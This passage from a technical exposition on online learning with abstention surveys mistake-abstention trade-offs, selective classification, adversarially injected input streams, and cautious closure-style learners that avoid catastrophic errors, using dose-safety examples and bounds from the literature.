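Approximation also works better for numbers than for labels. A model that is always within 0.01 of the true cost is good enough for choosing a route, but a rule that labels a dose "safe" or "harmful" is either right or completely wrong about that dose.

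In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv instead build a classifier that tries to match the performance of the best hypothesis in the class, abstaining on some region of inputs to do so. This region shrinks as the number of examples grows. Their exact method is computationally hard, so they also built an approximate version, which outperformed the usual practice of abstaining on inputs close to the decision boundary. But matching the best hypothesis also means sharing its mistakes. If the best threshold calls dose 10 safe when it is harmful, a classifier that agrees with it on dose 10 will harm the same patients.

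## How many abstentions does each permitted mistake save?

With a million hypotheses, a learner that may never be wrong can have to abstain 999,999 times. If it may be wrong once, 2,000 abstentions are enough. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, proved that a learner with *k* permitted mistakes and a finite class *H* needs at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

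abstentions, whatever the order of the inputs. They assume that the true rule is in the class. They also show the learner the correct answer after every round, including rounds on which it predicts. A KWIK learner sees nothing after a prediction, but this learner has to know when it has used up a mistake.

### Abstaining only when the minority is large

Suppose first that the learner may make one mistake. It counts how many hypotheses in the version space give each answer. If fewer than √|*H*| give the minority answer, it gives the majority answer. Otherwise it abstains. Either way, it then removes the hypotheses that were wrong.

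With a million hypotheses, the cutoff is 1,000. Before the first mistake, every abstention removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, whichever answer was correct, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times. If it makes a mistake, the minority was right, so fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain. The learner then switches to the enumeration algorithm and abstains fewer than 1,000 more times.

For larger *k*, the learner starts with a cutoff of $|H|^{k/(k+1)}$ and recalculates it after each mistake. With two permitted mistakes and a million hypotheses, the first cutoff is 10,000. The learner abstains at most 100 times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves at most 10,000 hypotheses and one permitted mistake. By the argument above, the learner then abstains at most 2 × √10,000 = 200 more times, for a total of at most 300.

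The last column below gives a tighter limit that Zhang and Chaudhuri proved, which counts mistakes and abstentions together.

| Permitted mistakes | Limit on abstentions | Limit on mistakes plus abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (enumeration) | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 19 (halving) | 0 | 19 |

The first permitted mistake lowers the limit on abstentions by about 998,000, the second by 1,700, and the next three by an average of 80 each. Whether a mistake is worth permitting therefore depends on how much worse it is than an abstention. If one mistake is as bad as 10,000 abstentions, permitting the first lowers the worst-case total, measured in abstentions, from 999,999 to 12,000, but permitting a second raises it to 20,300. If a mistake is irreparable, no reduction in abstentions justifies it, and the designer has to permit none.

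In the dose example, one permitted mistake lowers the limit from 100 abstentions to 2√101, or about 20. Sayedi and colleagues note that adjusting the cutoff as hypotheses drop out lowers this further, to about √(2|*H*|), or 14. They took the idea from a puzzle about using only two eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking.

The permitted mistake can easily be a catastrophe. When the doses arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, this learner never abstains and, like the halving algorithm, calls each dose safe until one injures a patient.

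Counting hypotheses becomes impractical when the class is very large. Suppose a treatment harms anyone who has at least one of an unknown set of risk factors, drawn from 40 candidates. There are about a trillion possible sets. For this class, Sayedi and colleagues give a fast method that sorts the factors into dangerous, harmless and undecided.

- If the patient has a dangerous factor, the learner predicts harm. If all the patient's factors are harmless, it predicts safety.
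- If the patient has exactly one undecided factor and no dangerous ones, it abstains, and the answer settles that factor.
- If the patient has two or more undecided factors and no dangerous ones, it predicts harm. If this is wrong, all of those factors are harmless.

Every mistake is a false alarm that settles at least two factors, and each abstention settles one, so twice the number of mistakes plus the number of abstentions is at most 40.

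### The Extended Littlestone dimension

The size of a class is a poor guide to the number of abstentions needed, as it was for mistake bounds. If one vial among a million is contaminated, a learner allowed one mistake never needs to abstain. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore extended the mistake tree to learners that can abstain. At each branching point, the adversary also marks one of the two branches as its reply if the learner abstains.

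The *Extended Littlestone dimension* for *k* mistakes is the largest number *m* for which some such tree has at least *m* steps on every top-to-bottom path with at most *k* mistakes. Each step is a round on which the learner errs or abstains.

In a small example, the doses run from 1 to 6, so the threshold is a whole number from 0 to 6, and the learner may make one mistake. The adversary starts with dose 3.

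| Learner's response | Adversary's reply | Thresholds left | Mistakes left | Further rounds the adversary can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | Harmful | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Harmful" | Safe | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Abstains | Safe | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the learner must abstain on dose 1 and, if the adversary calls that dose safe, on dose 2. In the last row, the adversary presents dose 5. Either reply leaves two possible thresholds, and one more dose distinguishes them. The adversary can therefore force at least three rounds of error or abstention in every case. No tree forces four, so the dimension is 3. With no permitted mistakes, the dimension would be 6, and with two it would be 2.

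Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm calculates the worst case for each of the three responses and chooses the response with the lowest worst case. In the example, saying "safe" and abstaining both leave at most two further rounds. A designer who wants to avoid mistakes should break such ties in favor of abstaining.

No other deterministic learner limited to *k* mistakes can guarantee a smaller total of mistakes and abstentions than this algorithm. Within that limit, a mistake and an abstention count equally. The guarantee covers only the worst order of inputs, so another learner may abstain less on typical ones.

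For the 101 thresholds, the dimension is 100, 13, 8, 7 and 6 for zero to four permitted mistakes. The halving algorithm can make six mistakes on this class. Limiting the learner to four mistakes keeps the worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions at six, because two of the mistakes become abstentions, and limiting it to three raises the total only to seven.

Also, no finite class of the same size is harder than thresholds. The limit in the last column of the million-hypothesis table applies to every finite class, and Zhang and Chaudhuri show that thresholds reach it exactly.

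Some infinite classes allow no gradual trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. Suppose an endless supply of vials contains at most three contaminated ones. A learner permitted three mistakes never has to abstain, because it can call every vial clean until it has found all three. If it is permitted only two, its abstentions have no finite limit, because after two mistakes any new vial might be the third contaminated one. For thresholds on a continuous scale, no finite number of permitted mistakes is enough to limit abstentions.

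The vials also show what happens when the true rule is outside the class. Suppose that up to *l* patients react differently from what the best rule predicts. If the learner may make fewer than *l* mistakes, it can have to abstain without limit, even if the class contains only one rule, since any new patient might be an exception. With *k* ≥ *l* permitted mistakes, Zhang and Chaudhuri limit the rounds of error or abstention to

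$$e\,(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1-l)}.$$

With 101 thresholds and up to three exceptions, the limit on abstentions is about 1,100 rounds for three permitted mistakes, 137 for four and 76 for five. The learner needs one permitted mistake per exception to have any finite limit, and only permitted mistakes beyond that number lower it. If 1 percent of a million patients are exceptions, the learner needs 10,000 permitted mistakes before its abstentions are limited at all.

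### What if the learner sees answers only when it abstains?

When the rule has too many exceptions, the learner may have to keep abstaining for as long as it runs. So Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, compare the learner with a classifier that also abstains. Their class consists of *N* classifiers, each of which may answer some inputs and abstain on others. The benchmark is the classifier that abstains least among those that make no mistakes on the whole sequence. It always exists because the class includes a classifier that abstains on every input.

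Abstaining here means referring the case to a slower, more reliable source, such as a laboratory test or a human reviewer. The learner receives the correct answer only when it abstains. Nobody checks its predictions, so it gets no signal when it makes a mistake.

The learner's version space contains every classifier that it has not yet seen make a mistake. If they all give the same answer for an input, the learner gives that answer too. Otherwise it tosses a biased coin.

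1. With probability *p*, it abstains, sees the correct answer, and drops every classifier that gave a wrong one.
2. With probability 1 − *p*, it gives any answer that one of the remaining classifiers gives.

The coin tosses add at most *pT* abstentions on average to those of the benchmark. The learner makes a mistake only when it repeats the wrong answer of a classifier it has not ruled out. Each time a remaining classifier is wrong, the learner rules it out with probability *p*, so each classifier gives fewer than 1/*p* undetected wrong answers on average. This holds even if an adversary sees everything the learner has done, because the adversary can't predict the next toss. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most *N*/*p*.

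For 100 classifiers and a million rounds, *p* = 0.01 gives at most 10,000 excess abstentions and 10,000 mistakes on average. If we ignore the number of classifiers, setting *p* to $T^{-\mu}$ gives about $T^{\mu}$ mistakes and $T^{1-\mu}$ excess abstentions. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 of each when $\mu = 1/2$, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 excess abstentions when $\mu = 1/4$. Halving the mistakes doubles the excess abstentions. A limit on mistakes that did not grow with the number of rounds would require excess abstentions on a constant fraction of rounds.

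Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on these exponents. To see why, suppose a million patients of the same type arrive. One classifier calls treatment safe for them, and another abstains. The benchmark never abstains if treatment never harms these patients, but it abstains every time if treatment harms one in 1,000.

A learner that abstains 1,000 times in the first world sees 1,000 harmless results. In the second world, it has a 37 percent chance of seeing the same results, in which case it treats the other 999,000 patients and harms about 999, so it makes at least about 370 mistakes on average. For a learner that abstains *K* times, the same argument with a risk of about 1/*K* gives on the order of *T*/*K* mistakes. The product of mistakes and excess abstentions must therefore be at least of order *T*, even if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution.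 *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves the same kind of trade-off for streams that mix ordinary and injected inputs.

The dependence on *N* is less settled. For independent draws, Gangrade and colleagues replace *N* with a logarithm, but their method can't reduce excess abstentions below about √*T*. They leave open whether the same improvement is possible against an adversary without abstaining more.

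The error-free benchmark is also demanding. If every type of patient has even a tiny risk of harm, over a long enough run only the classifier that always abstains is likely to make no mistakes. A learner could then abstain every time and still have no excess abstentions. In Gangrade and colleagues' tests on small photographs and gas-sensor readings, none of their 600 classifiers was free of errors, so they dropped a classifier only when its observed errors exceeded a small tolerance. The learner abstained about as often as the most accurate classifier, or less, but their theorems do not cover this version.

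A designer can instead allow a fixed error rate. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025), Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano study a hospital that learns whether a patient is sick only by paying for a test. With high probability, their method keeps the share of misclassified patients below a chosen level throughout the run. It needs about √*T* more tests than a benchmark policy that knows the true model from the start. A level of 1 percent allows no mistakes in the first 99 rounds but 10,000 in a million. Baharav and colleagues assume that patients are independent draws from one distribution and that their risk follows a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of their features into a probability.

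### Abstention at a fixed price

The other common approach sets a price *c* for each abstention, counts each mistake as 1, and adds everything up. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, show that this can make regret far smaller. Their learner sees the correct answer every round, and they compare it with the best of *N* hypotheses, none of which may abstain. If *c* is below ½, its expected regret is at most

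$$\frac{\ln N}{2(1-2c)}$$

for any horizon. With 101 thresholds and *c* = 0.4, this is about 11.5. Without abstention, the limit for a million rounds was about 1,520.

The method starts from the weighted learner for the agnostic setting. Suppose hypotheses with 90 percent of the weight predict that a dose is safe. The ordinary learner answers "safe" with probability 0.9 and "harmful" with probability 0.1. The new learner abstains with probability 0.2 and otherwise answers "safe", so abstentions replace all of the "harmful" answers and an equal number of "safe" ones. Whether or not the dose is safe, half of the replaced answers would have been wrong, so their average loss is ½, while the loss from an abstention is only *c*. This reduces the learner's loss a little whenever its hypotheses disagree, and these reductions offset the part of the regret that would otherwise grow like √*T*.

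It matters that the learner sees the answer even when it abstains. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), the learner sees it only when it predicts, as when a voice assistant asks the user to rephrase a question and never learns whether its first guess was right. The hypotheses may also abstain, which makes the benchmark harder to match. The paper's upper bound on regret against an adversary grows like √*T*, and is about 3,300 for 101 hypotheses, a million rounds and *c* = 0.4.

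Neu and Zhivotovskiy's limit holds only on average over the learner's random choices. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) gives a version that holds with high probability.

But both versions combine mistakes and abstentions into a single loss. At *c* = 0.4, a learner that makes 100 mistakes and never abstains has the same loss as one that abstains 250 times and makes no mistakes. If some hypothesis is never wrong, the regret limit caps expected mistakes at 11.5, but the halving algorithm makes at most 6 and never abstains. If the best threshold is wrong for 1 percent of a million patients, the learner's loss may reach about 10,011, and nearly all of that may come from mistakes.

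Lowering *c*, the penalty for each abstention, does not fix this. At *c* = 0.001, one mistake counts as much as 1,000 abstentions, and the regret limit falls to about 2.3. But the benchmark still makes 10,000 mistakes and never abstains, so a learner that also makes 10,000 mistakes still meets the guarantee.

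## What if an adversary slips inputs into an otherwise ordinary stream?

The limits so far apply either when an adversary may pick every input or when all inputs come from one fixed distribution. Many real streams are mixed. Most of a hospital's patients are ordinary, but some have symptoms unlike anything in its records, and somebody may plant misleading cases. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model for such streams. The adversary first picks a distribution for the ordinary inputs and a true rule from the hypothesis class. Each round then has four steps.

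1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input. If it does, it may pick any input. If not, the input is a fresh draw from the ordinary distribution.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from.
3. The learner predicts a label or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label, which is truthful even for an injected input.

Mistakes count on every round, but abstentions count only on ordinary rounds, so a learner can decline any number of injected inputs without penalty. However, it must judge from a single input whether to be suspicious, and it never finds out whether it was right.

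If the adversary injects nothing, this is i.i.d. learning. If it injects every input, this is worst-case learning, except that the learner can avoid all loss by always abstaining. This scoring is generous to the learner because abstaining on an injected input adds no loss. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in unfamiliar weather. An attacker who staged a thousand strange scenes a day would make the driver take over a thousand times without adding to the car's loss.

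### Why the VC dimension matters again

Thresholds on a continuous scale have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the midpoint adversary can keep forcing mistakes on any learner that must always answer. But Goel and colleagues show that a learner that answers only when all remaining thresholds agree does as well in the mixed model as on i.i.d. inputs. It makes no mistakes and abstains on at most 2 log *T* ordinary inputs on average, or about 28 in a million rounds. Injected doses can't raise this limit, because their correct labels can only narrow the range in doubt. If the adversary plays midpoints, the learner can abstain on them without penalty.

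The same caution fails for slightly richer classes. Suppose the safe doses form an interval, which may be tiny or empty. As long as every dose so far has been harmful, any new dose might be safe, so the cautious learner may abstain forever. Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner predict only when the nearest known doses on either side have the same label, and abstain otherwise. For a single interval, this learner makes at most one mistake, because the mistake reveals where the interval is, and its abstentions on ordinary inputs again grow only like log *T*. That mistake withholds a safe dose, but if the interval contained the harmful doses instead, the mistake would be giving a harmful dose, which is a catastrophe.

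### When the learner knows the ordinary distribution

Goel and colleagues extend this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension *d*, if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that the version space *V* *shatters* *k* fresh ordinary inputs, meaning that its hypotheses can label them in every possible way. For thresholds, $\rho_1$ is the chance that a fresh dose falls in the range in doubt. The learner starts with *k* = *d*.

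1. It works out what $\rho_k$ would become if the correct answer were "yes", and if it were "no".
2. If both values are at least 60 percent of the current $\rho_k$, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it gives the answer with the larger value.
4. Once $\rho_k$ has fallen to $T^{-k}$, it moves on to *k* − 1. After the last level, it answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree.

Each mistake leaves the learner with the smaller value, so $\rho_k$ drops by at least 40 percent. That allows about 2*k* log *T* mistakes at level *k*, and about *d*² log *T* in total.

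To see why the learner seldom abstains on ordinary inputs, suppose the version space would still shatter some group of *k* inputs whichever label the new input had. Then it shatters all *k* + 1 inputs together. If the version space rarely shatters *k* + 1 ordinary inputs, few ordinary inputs can meet this condition. Goel and colleagues prove that an ordinary input triggers an abstention with probability at most $5\rho_{k+1}/\rho_k$. This is at most 5/*T* while the learner is at level *k*, so the learner abstains on about five ordinary inputs per level and at most 6*d* in total.

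They conjectured that the number of mistakes need only grow in proportion to *d*. Blanchard and colleagues proved this in 2026 by replacing the separate levels with a single *weighted shattering potential*:

$$\Theta_\beta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V).$$

The learner abstains if both answers would keep more than three quarters of the potential, and otherwise gives the answer that would keep more. The potential starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$, never falls below 1, and loses at least a quarter with each mistake. Therefore

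$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{abstentions on ordinary inputs}] \le \frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

The limit on mistakes holds in every run, while the limit on abstentions holds only on average. With *d* = 10, a million rounds and β = *T*, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most 2 ordinary inputs.

This is a bad trade-off if mistakes are catastrophic. For thresholds, the formula allows 48 mistakes and 2 abstentions, while the cautious learner makes no mistakes and abstains about 28 times.

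### What does not knowing the distribution cost?

A hospital rarely knows the exact distribution of its ordinary patients, and it can't simply estimate that distribution from past cases, because an adversary may have planted some of them. Goel and colleagues handled classes of VC dimension 1 and boxes without knowing the distribution, and both mistakes and abstentions grew roughly like √*T*.

For example, the safe combinations of two drugs form a box when each dose must stay within its own limits. The learner tracks the smallest box that contains every combination known to be safe. It calls a doubtful combination harmful only if expanding the box to include it would take the box past many earlier inputs, and otherwise it abstains. The box can grow past each input only once per drug, which limits the number of mistakes. The learner calls a combination safe only when every box not yet ruled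 out contains it, so all its mistakes are false alarms, and it never causes a catastrophe if the only catastrophe is calling a harmful combination safe.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that no learner can beat √*T* in general without knowing the distribution, even at VC dimension 1. The construction is a tree, which we can picture as a password with 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 1,000. Each input is a string, and the correct label is "yes" if the password begins with that string.

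A million rounds are split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In block *i*, each input consists of the first *i* − 1 symbols of the password followed by a random symbol, so the correct answer is "yes" for only one of the 1,000 possible strings. The adversary picks one block at random to be the ordinary one and injects all the inputs in the others.

Until the right string appears, each new string has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the right one, so answering "no" has at least that chance of being a mistake. Abstaining adds 1/1,000 to the count on average, because abstentions count only in ordinary blocks and only one block in 1,000 is ordinary. The learner has to take one of these two risks hundreds of times per block, and what it learns in one block is of no use in the next. The proof shows that mistakes and counted abstentions total at least about 200. A learner that knew the ordinary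 distribution could abstain in the 999 other blocks without adding to the count, and make at most one mistake in the ordinary block.

Edelman and Goel also gave a general method for learning without knowing the distribution, based on *robust witnesses*, small sets of past examples that support a prediction no matter what truthful examples the adversary adds. For instance, if dose 60 is safe, dose 40 cannot be harmful, whatever doses are injected. The learner scores small groups of past examples by how uncertain they are given the rest of the history, and it predicts only if a mistake would lower the total score by a set amount. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, mistakes and abstentions together grow roughly like $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 for a million rounds. Edelman and Goel left higher dimensions open.

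### From AbstainBoost to the square root of *dT*

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, handled every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary is *oblivious*, meaning it fixes all its injections in advance. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs a "weak learner" for every group of rounds, up to a certain size, that might be ordinary. Each weak learner estimates shattering probabilities from its group's inputs alone. Some group contains only ordinary inputs, but the algorithm can't identify it. It therefore ignores the first predictions of each weak learner, follows the majority if enough weak learners still give an answer, and abstains otherwise. There are far too many groups to run this in practice.

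AbstainBoost makes at most about $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and abstains on about $d^2T^{1-\alpha}$ ordinary inputs, for any α between 0 and 1/3 that the designer chooses. Setting α = 1/4 makes both grow like $T^{3/4}$. With $d = 10$, however, the abstention bound then exceeds the number of rounds, $T$, until $T$ passes 100 million, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap by adapting their potential. They replaced $\rho_k$ with a weighted count of the groups of *k* past inputs whose labels the rest of the history leaves open. Further copies of an input leave this count unchanged. With the plain fraction of open groups, an adversary could inject many copies of one input and drive the fraction toward zero, because the copies settle one another's labels even though the learner has found out nothing new about ordinary inputs.

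One can bound the number of abstentions by imagining the ordinary inputs shuffled while the injected ones stay in place. In any history, only about *d*/β inputs would make the learner abstain if they came last. Each ordinary input is equally likely to come last, so the chance of abstaining falls as ordinary inputs accumulate. Giving older inputs more weight removes a leftover factor of log *T*.

This gives about $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions, or √(*dT*) of each when balanced. A version of the password argument with *d* separate trees shows that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The table compares the guarantees for *d* = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

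| Guarantee | Mistakes | Abstentions on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Known distribution, Goel and colleagues | 1,400 | 10 |
| Known distribution, Blanchard and colleagues | 140 | 1 |
| Unknown distribution, oblivious adversary, Yu and Blanchard | 32,000 | no useful limit |
| Unknown distribution, oblivious adversary, Blanchard and colleagues | 3,200 | 3,200 |

The constants matter at this scale, since including them makes the limit on mistakes in the last row about 21,500. The lower bound is also loose, because it proves only that a learner abstaining on at most 1,000 ordinary inputs may have to make about 10 mistakes.

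### Adaptive adversaries and hidden labels

An *adaptive* adversary chooses its injections in response to what has happened so far. The guarantees for a known distribution hold against it, and so do those for boxes and for classes of VC dimension 1. But the shuffling argument fails, because reordering the ordinary inputs would change the injections.

For an unknown distribution, Blanchard and colleagues therefore need an extra condition, a finite *reduction dimension*. It limits how many different version spaces a small number of labeled examples can produce on a given set of inputs. Linear classifiers satisfy it, and for them the trade-off depends on *T* almost as before. However, the bounds also contain the fifth powers of both the number of features and log *T*. With nine features, which gives a VC dimension of 10, the bounds are too loose to be useful over a million rounds. Whether a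 learner can handle every class with a finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary is still open.

In some applications, the learner never finds out the correct label after it abstains. This doesn't affect the guarantees for a known distribution, because the learner only needs to update its version space after mistakes, which it always sees. For an unknown distribution and an oblivious adversary, Blanchard and colleagues keep the same trade-off but add a term of order *d* log³ *T* to the bound on abstentions. With *d* = 10 and a million rounds, that term is roughly 30,000, about ten times the balanced figure of 3,200. Their bounds for adaptive adversaries already allow for hidden labels.

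### What does it cost to push mistakes down?

None of these general guarantees caps the number of catastrophes over an unlimited number of rounds if the learner must answer nearly all ordinary inputs. From a million rounds to a billion, *d* log *T* rises from about 140 to 210, and √(*dT*) rises from about 3,200 to 100,000. Such growth is tolerable in the application that Blanchard and colleagues describe, where a processor guesses which branch a program will take and a wrong guess only wastes computing time. It is much less tolerable in the medical and driving examples.

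A designer who knows the distribution can lower the number of mistakes by choosing a smaller β. With *d* = 10, the formulas give these limits:

| β | Mistakes | Share of rounds with a counted abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 240 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 2% |
| 10 | 83 | 20% |

If β stays fixed, the limit on mistakes no longer depends on the number of rounds. A learner with β = 100 makes at most 160 mistakes even in a billion rounds, but it may decline 20 million ordinary inputs. So the number of mistakes can stay finite if the learner is allowed to keep abstaining at a constant rate, although 160 catastrophes would still be far too many for most purposes.

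The guarantee is weaker when the learner doesn't know the distribution. Ignoring constants, the number of mistakes times the number of counted abstentions is about *dT*, or 10 million for *d* = 10 and a million rounds. Limiting mistakes to 1,000 means accepting 10,000 counted abstentions, and limiting them to 100 means accepting 100,000. If the limit is 10 mistakes, the learner can abstain on every ordinary input and still meet the guarantee.

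## What if only one kind of error is catastrophic?

Most of the limits so far count every wrong answer alike, but often only one kind does irreparable harm. Suppose the only catastrophe is calling an unsafe input safe. Calling a safe input unsafe, a *false refusal*, just deprives somebody of a benefit. Suppose also that the learner sees the true label after every round, even when it refuses, perhaps because a laboratory tests every dose. (The counts are very different if refusals reveal nothing.)

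### The cautious rule

In the realizable case, a learner can then avoid all catastrophes, whatever the inputs and the horizon, by labeling an input "safe" only if every hypothesis in the version space does. As with the enumeration algorithm, the true rule never leaves the version space, so an input that every hypothesis labels "safe" is safe.

The learner can still refuse safe inputs, but no learner that is certain to avoid catastrophes can refuse fewer of them on any sequence. The labels arrive whatever the learner decides, so every learner has the same version space. If any hypothesis in that space calls a new input unsafe, that hypothesis might be the true rule, so a learner that is certain to avoid catastrophes must refuse the input.

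In the dose example, the cautious learner calls a dose safe only if it is no higher than the highest dose already known to be safe. If every dose is safe and the doses arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, it refuses all 100. The halving algorithm makes at most 6 mistakes, counting both kinds, but all 6 can be catastrophes. If the doses arrive in random order, the cautious learner wrongly refuses a dose only if that dose is higher than every safe dose before it, which happens about 5 times on average.

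On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, the number of false refusals has no limit. An adversary can set the threshold at 1 and present the doses ½, ⅔, ¾, ⅘ and so on. Each dose is safe but higher than all the earlier ones, so the learner refuses every one.

### The closure algorithm

Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, describe a particularly simple form of the cautious rule for *intersection-closed* classes. In such a class, the set of inputs shared by all hypotheses that contain a given group of safe inputs is itself a hypothesis. For example, if each of two drugs has a lower and an upper dose limit, the safe combinations form a rectangle, and the overlap of several rectangles is again a rectangle.

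The *closure algorithm* has three steps.

1. The learner starts with the smallest set in the class, which is usually empty.
2. It calls an input safe only if the input lies in its current set.
3. If it refuses an input that turns out to be safe, it expands its set to the smallest one in the class that contains every input known to be safe.

Suppose the combinations (20, 30) and (40, 10) are safe. The smallest rectangle containing both runs from 20 to 40 for the first drug and from 10 to 30 for the second. The learner can call (30, 20) safe without having seen it, because any rectangle that contains the first two combinations also contains this one.

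The smallest set lies inside the true set, so it contains no unsafe inputs and always fits the data, and unsafe examples never change it. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026) shows that the algorithm's errors are exactly the safe inputs it has missed, and that extra correct examples cannot make it worse, even if somebody chooses them to do harm.

Each false refusal enlarges the set, so the number of false refusals can't exceed the number of times the set can grow. With whole-unit doses from 1 to 100 for both drugs, the first false refusal creates a rectangle of one point, and each later one moves at least one side outward. The width and height can each grow by 99 units, so the learner makes at most 1 + 99 + 99 = 199 false refusals. Halving makes at most 24 mistakes on this class, but they may be catastrophes.

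If the inputs arrive in random order, Helmbold and colleagues prove a limit on false refusals that does not depend on how finely the doses are measured. The learner wrongly refuses the input in round *t* only if it is safe and lies outside the smallest rectangle around the earlier safe ones. Among any *t* inputs, at most four would be wrongly refused if they came last, one for each side of the rectangle. Each input is equally likely to come last, so the chance of a false refusal in round *t* is at most 4/*t*. Over a million rounds, these chances add up to fewer than 58 false refusals on average. For other intersection-closed classes, the VC dimension replaces the 4.

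This caution adds little error when inputs are drawn independently at random. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the closure algorithm's error rate is then within a constant factor of the best possible on every intersection-closed class.

Which answer is dangerous matters a great deal. If a treatment is safe only for patients who meet every condition on an unknown list, the class is intersection-closed, and with 40 traits the cautious learner makes at most 41 false refusals. A KWIK learner may have to abstain exponentially more often because it must also learn to recognize unsafe patients, while the cautious learner is correct whenever it refuses one.

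Now suppose the treatment is safe for patients with *at least one* of an unknown set of protective traits. This class is not intersection-closed. If all 40 traits are protective and each patient has exactly 20 of them, the cautious learner refuses every new combination, and there are about 138 billion combinations. Every earlier patient had at least one of the 20 traits that the new patient lacks, so the learner cannot rule out that only those 20 are protective.

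Natarajan's *Some Results on Learning* (1989) explains why intersections matter. In this version of the problem, which Natarajan traces to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, the learner sees only safe examples and must output a hypothesis from its class that contains no unsafe inputs. Suppose two hypotheses overlap in a set that is not in the class, and all the examples come from the overlap. Either hypothesis may be true, so the learner's answer must lie inside both. But it cannot equal the overlap, so it misses some safe inputs however many examples the learner sees. Natarajan proves that such learning is feasible exactly when the class is closed under intersection and does not grow too quickly with the length of the inputs. For the 101 thresholds, about 922 safe examples are enough to give a learner a 99 percent chance of refusing at most 1 percent of safe doses.

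The cautious rule can still be useful for classes that are not intersection-closed, because the set of inputs it accepts need not be a hypothesis in the class. One could also add the missing intersections to the class, but Helmbold and colleagues warn that this may greatly increase the VC dimension. For example, if exactly one of 100 vials is contaminated, adding the intersections raises the VC dimension from 1 to 99.

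### Trading catastrophes for false refusals

A single mistake bound hides which errors the learner makes, so a more informative guarantee is a pair of limits, *p* on catastrophes and *q* on false refusals. For thresholds, one can calculate exactly which pairs are possible. Let *N*(*p*, *q*) be the largest number of thresholds for which a learner can guarantee both limits. The learner can risk calling a dose safe if at most *N*(*p* − 1, *q*) of the remaining thresholds make it harmful, and it can risk refusing if at most *N*(*p*, *q* − 1) make it safe. An adversary wins only if it can find a dose for which neither holds, so

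$$N(p,q) = N(p-1,q) + N(p,q-1) + 1 = \binom{p+q+2}{p+1} - 1,$$

where *N* is 0 if either limit is negative.

| Permitted catastrophes | False refusals, 100 doses | False refusals, a million doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 12 | 1,412 |
| 2 | 6 | 179 |
| 3 | 4 | 67 |
| 6 | 2 | 20 |
| 12 | 1 | 9 |

With 100 doses and one permitted catastrophe, for instance, the learner at first calls doses up to 13 safe and refuses the rest. If dose 13 turns out harmful, 13 thresholds remain, and the cautious rule makes at most 12 false refusals. If the learner refuses dose 14 and it turns out safe, the learner can then call doses up to 26 safe. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, count the two kinds of error separately and give an optimal strategy for trading one against the other.

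For some infinite classes, allowing one catastrophic error reduces the number of false refusals from unlimited to zero. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies lopsided mistake trees, in which a path ends after a set number of labels of one kind. Its example is a class where exactly one of infinitely many inputs is positive, like one contaminated vial in an endless supply. A learner that starts by calling every vial clean makes at most one mistake, but that mistake is catastrophic. A learner that must avoid it refuses clean vials until the contaminated one arrives, which may never happen.

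#### Why cost weights don't limit either count

A designer might instead decide that one catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 false refusals and minimize the weighted total. With 100 doses, this favors the cautious rule, because 100 refusals weigh less than one catastrophe. With a million doses, the cautious rule's total can reach 1,000,000, while the total for the learner with two permitted catastrophes is at most 2,179. Measuring the doses more finely therefore makes catastrophes acceptable under this weighting, although they are no less harmful than before.

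If no rule is perfect, the error counts can grow without limit. Suppose patients of one type keep arriving and a treatment harms one in 2,000 of them at random. The expected loss per patient is 0.5 for treating and almost 1 for refusing. The policy that minimizes expected loss treats everyone and causes about 500 catastrophes in a million rounds and 500,000 in a billion. If the treatment harms one in 500, that policy refuses everyone, and nearly all of its refusals are false. As with penalties inside the reward, a larger weight on catastrophes only lowers the risk at which the learner switches from treating to refusing, and does not limit either count.

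### What does one wrong label do?

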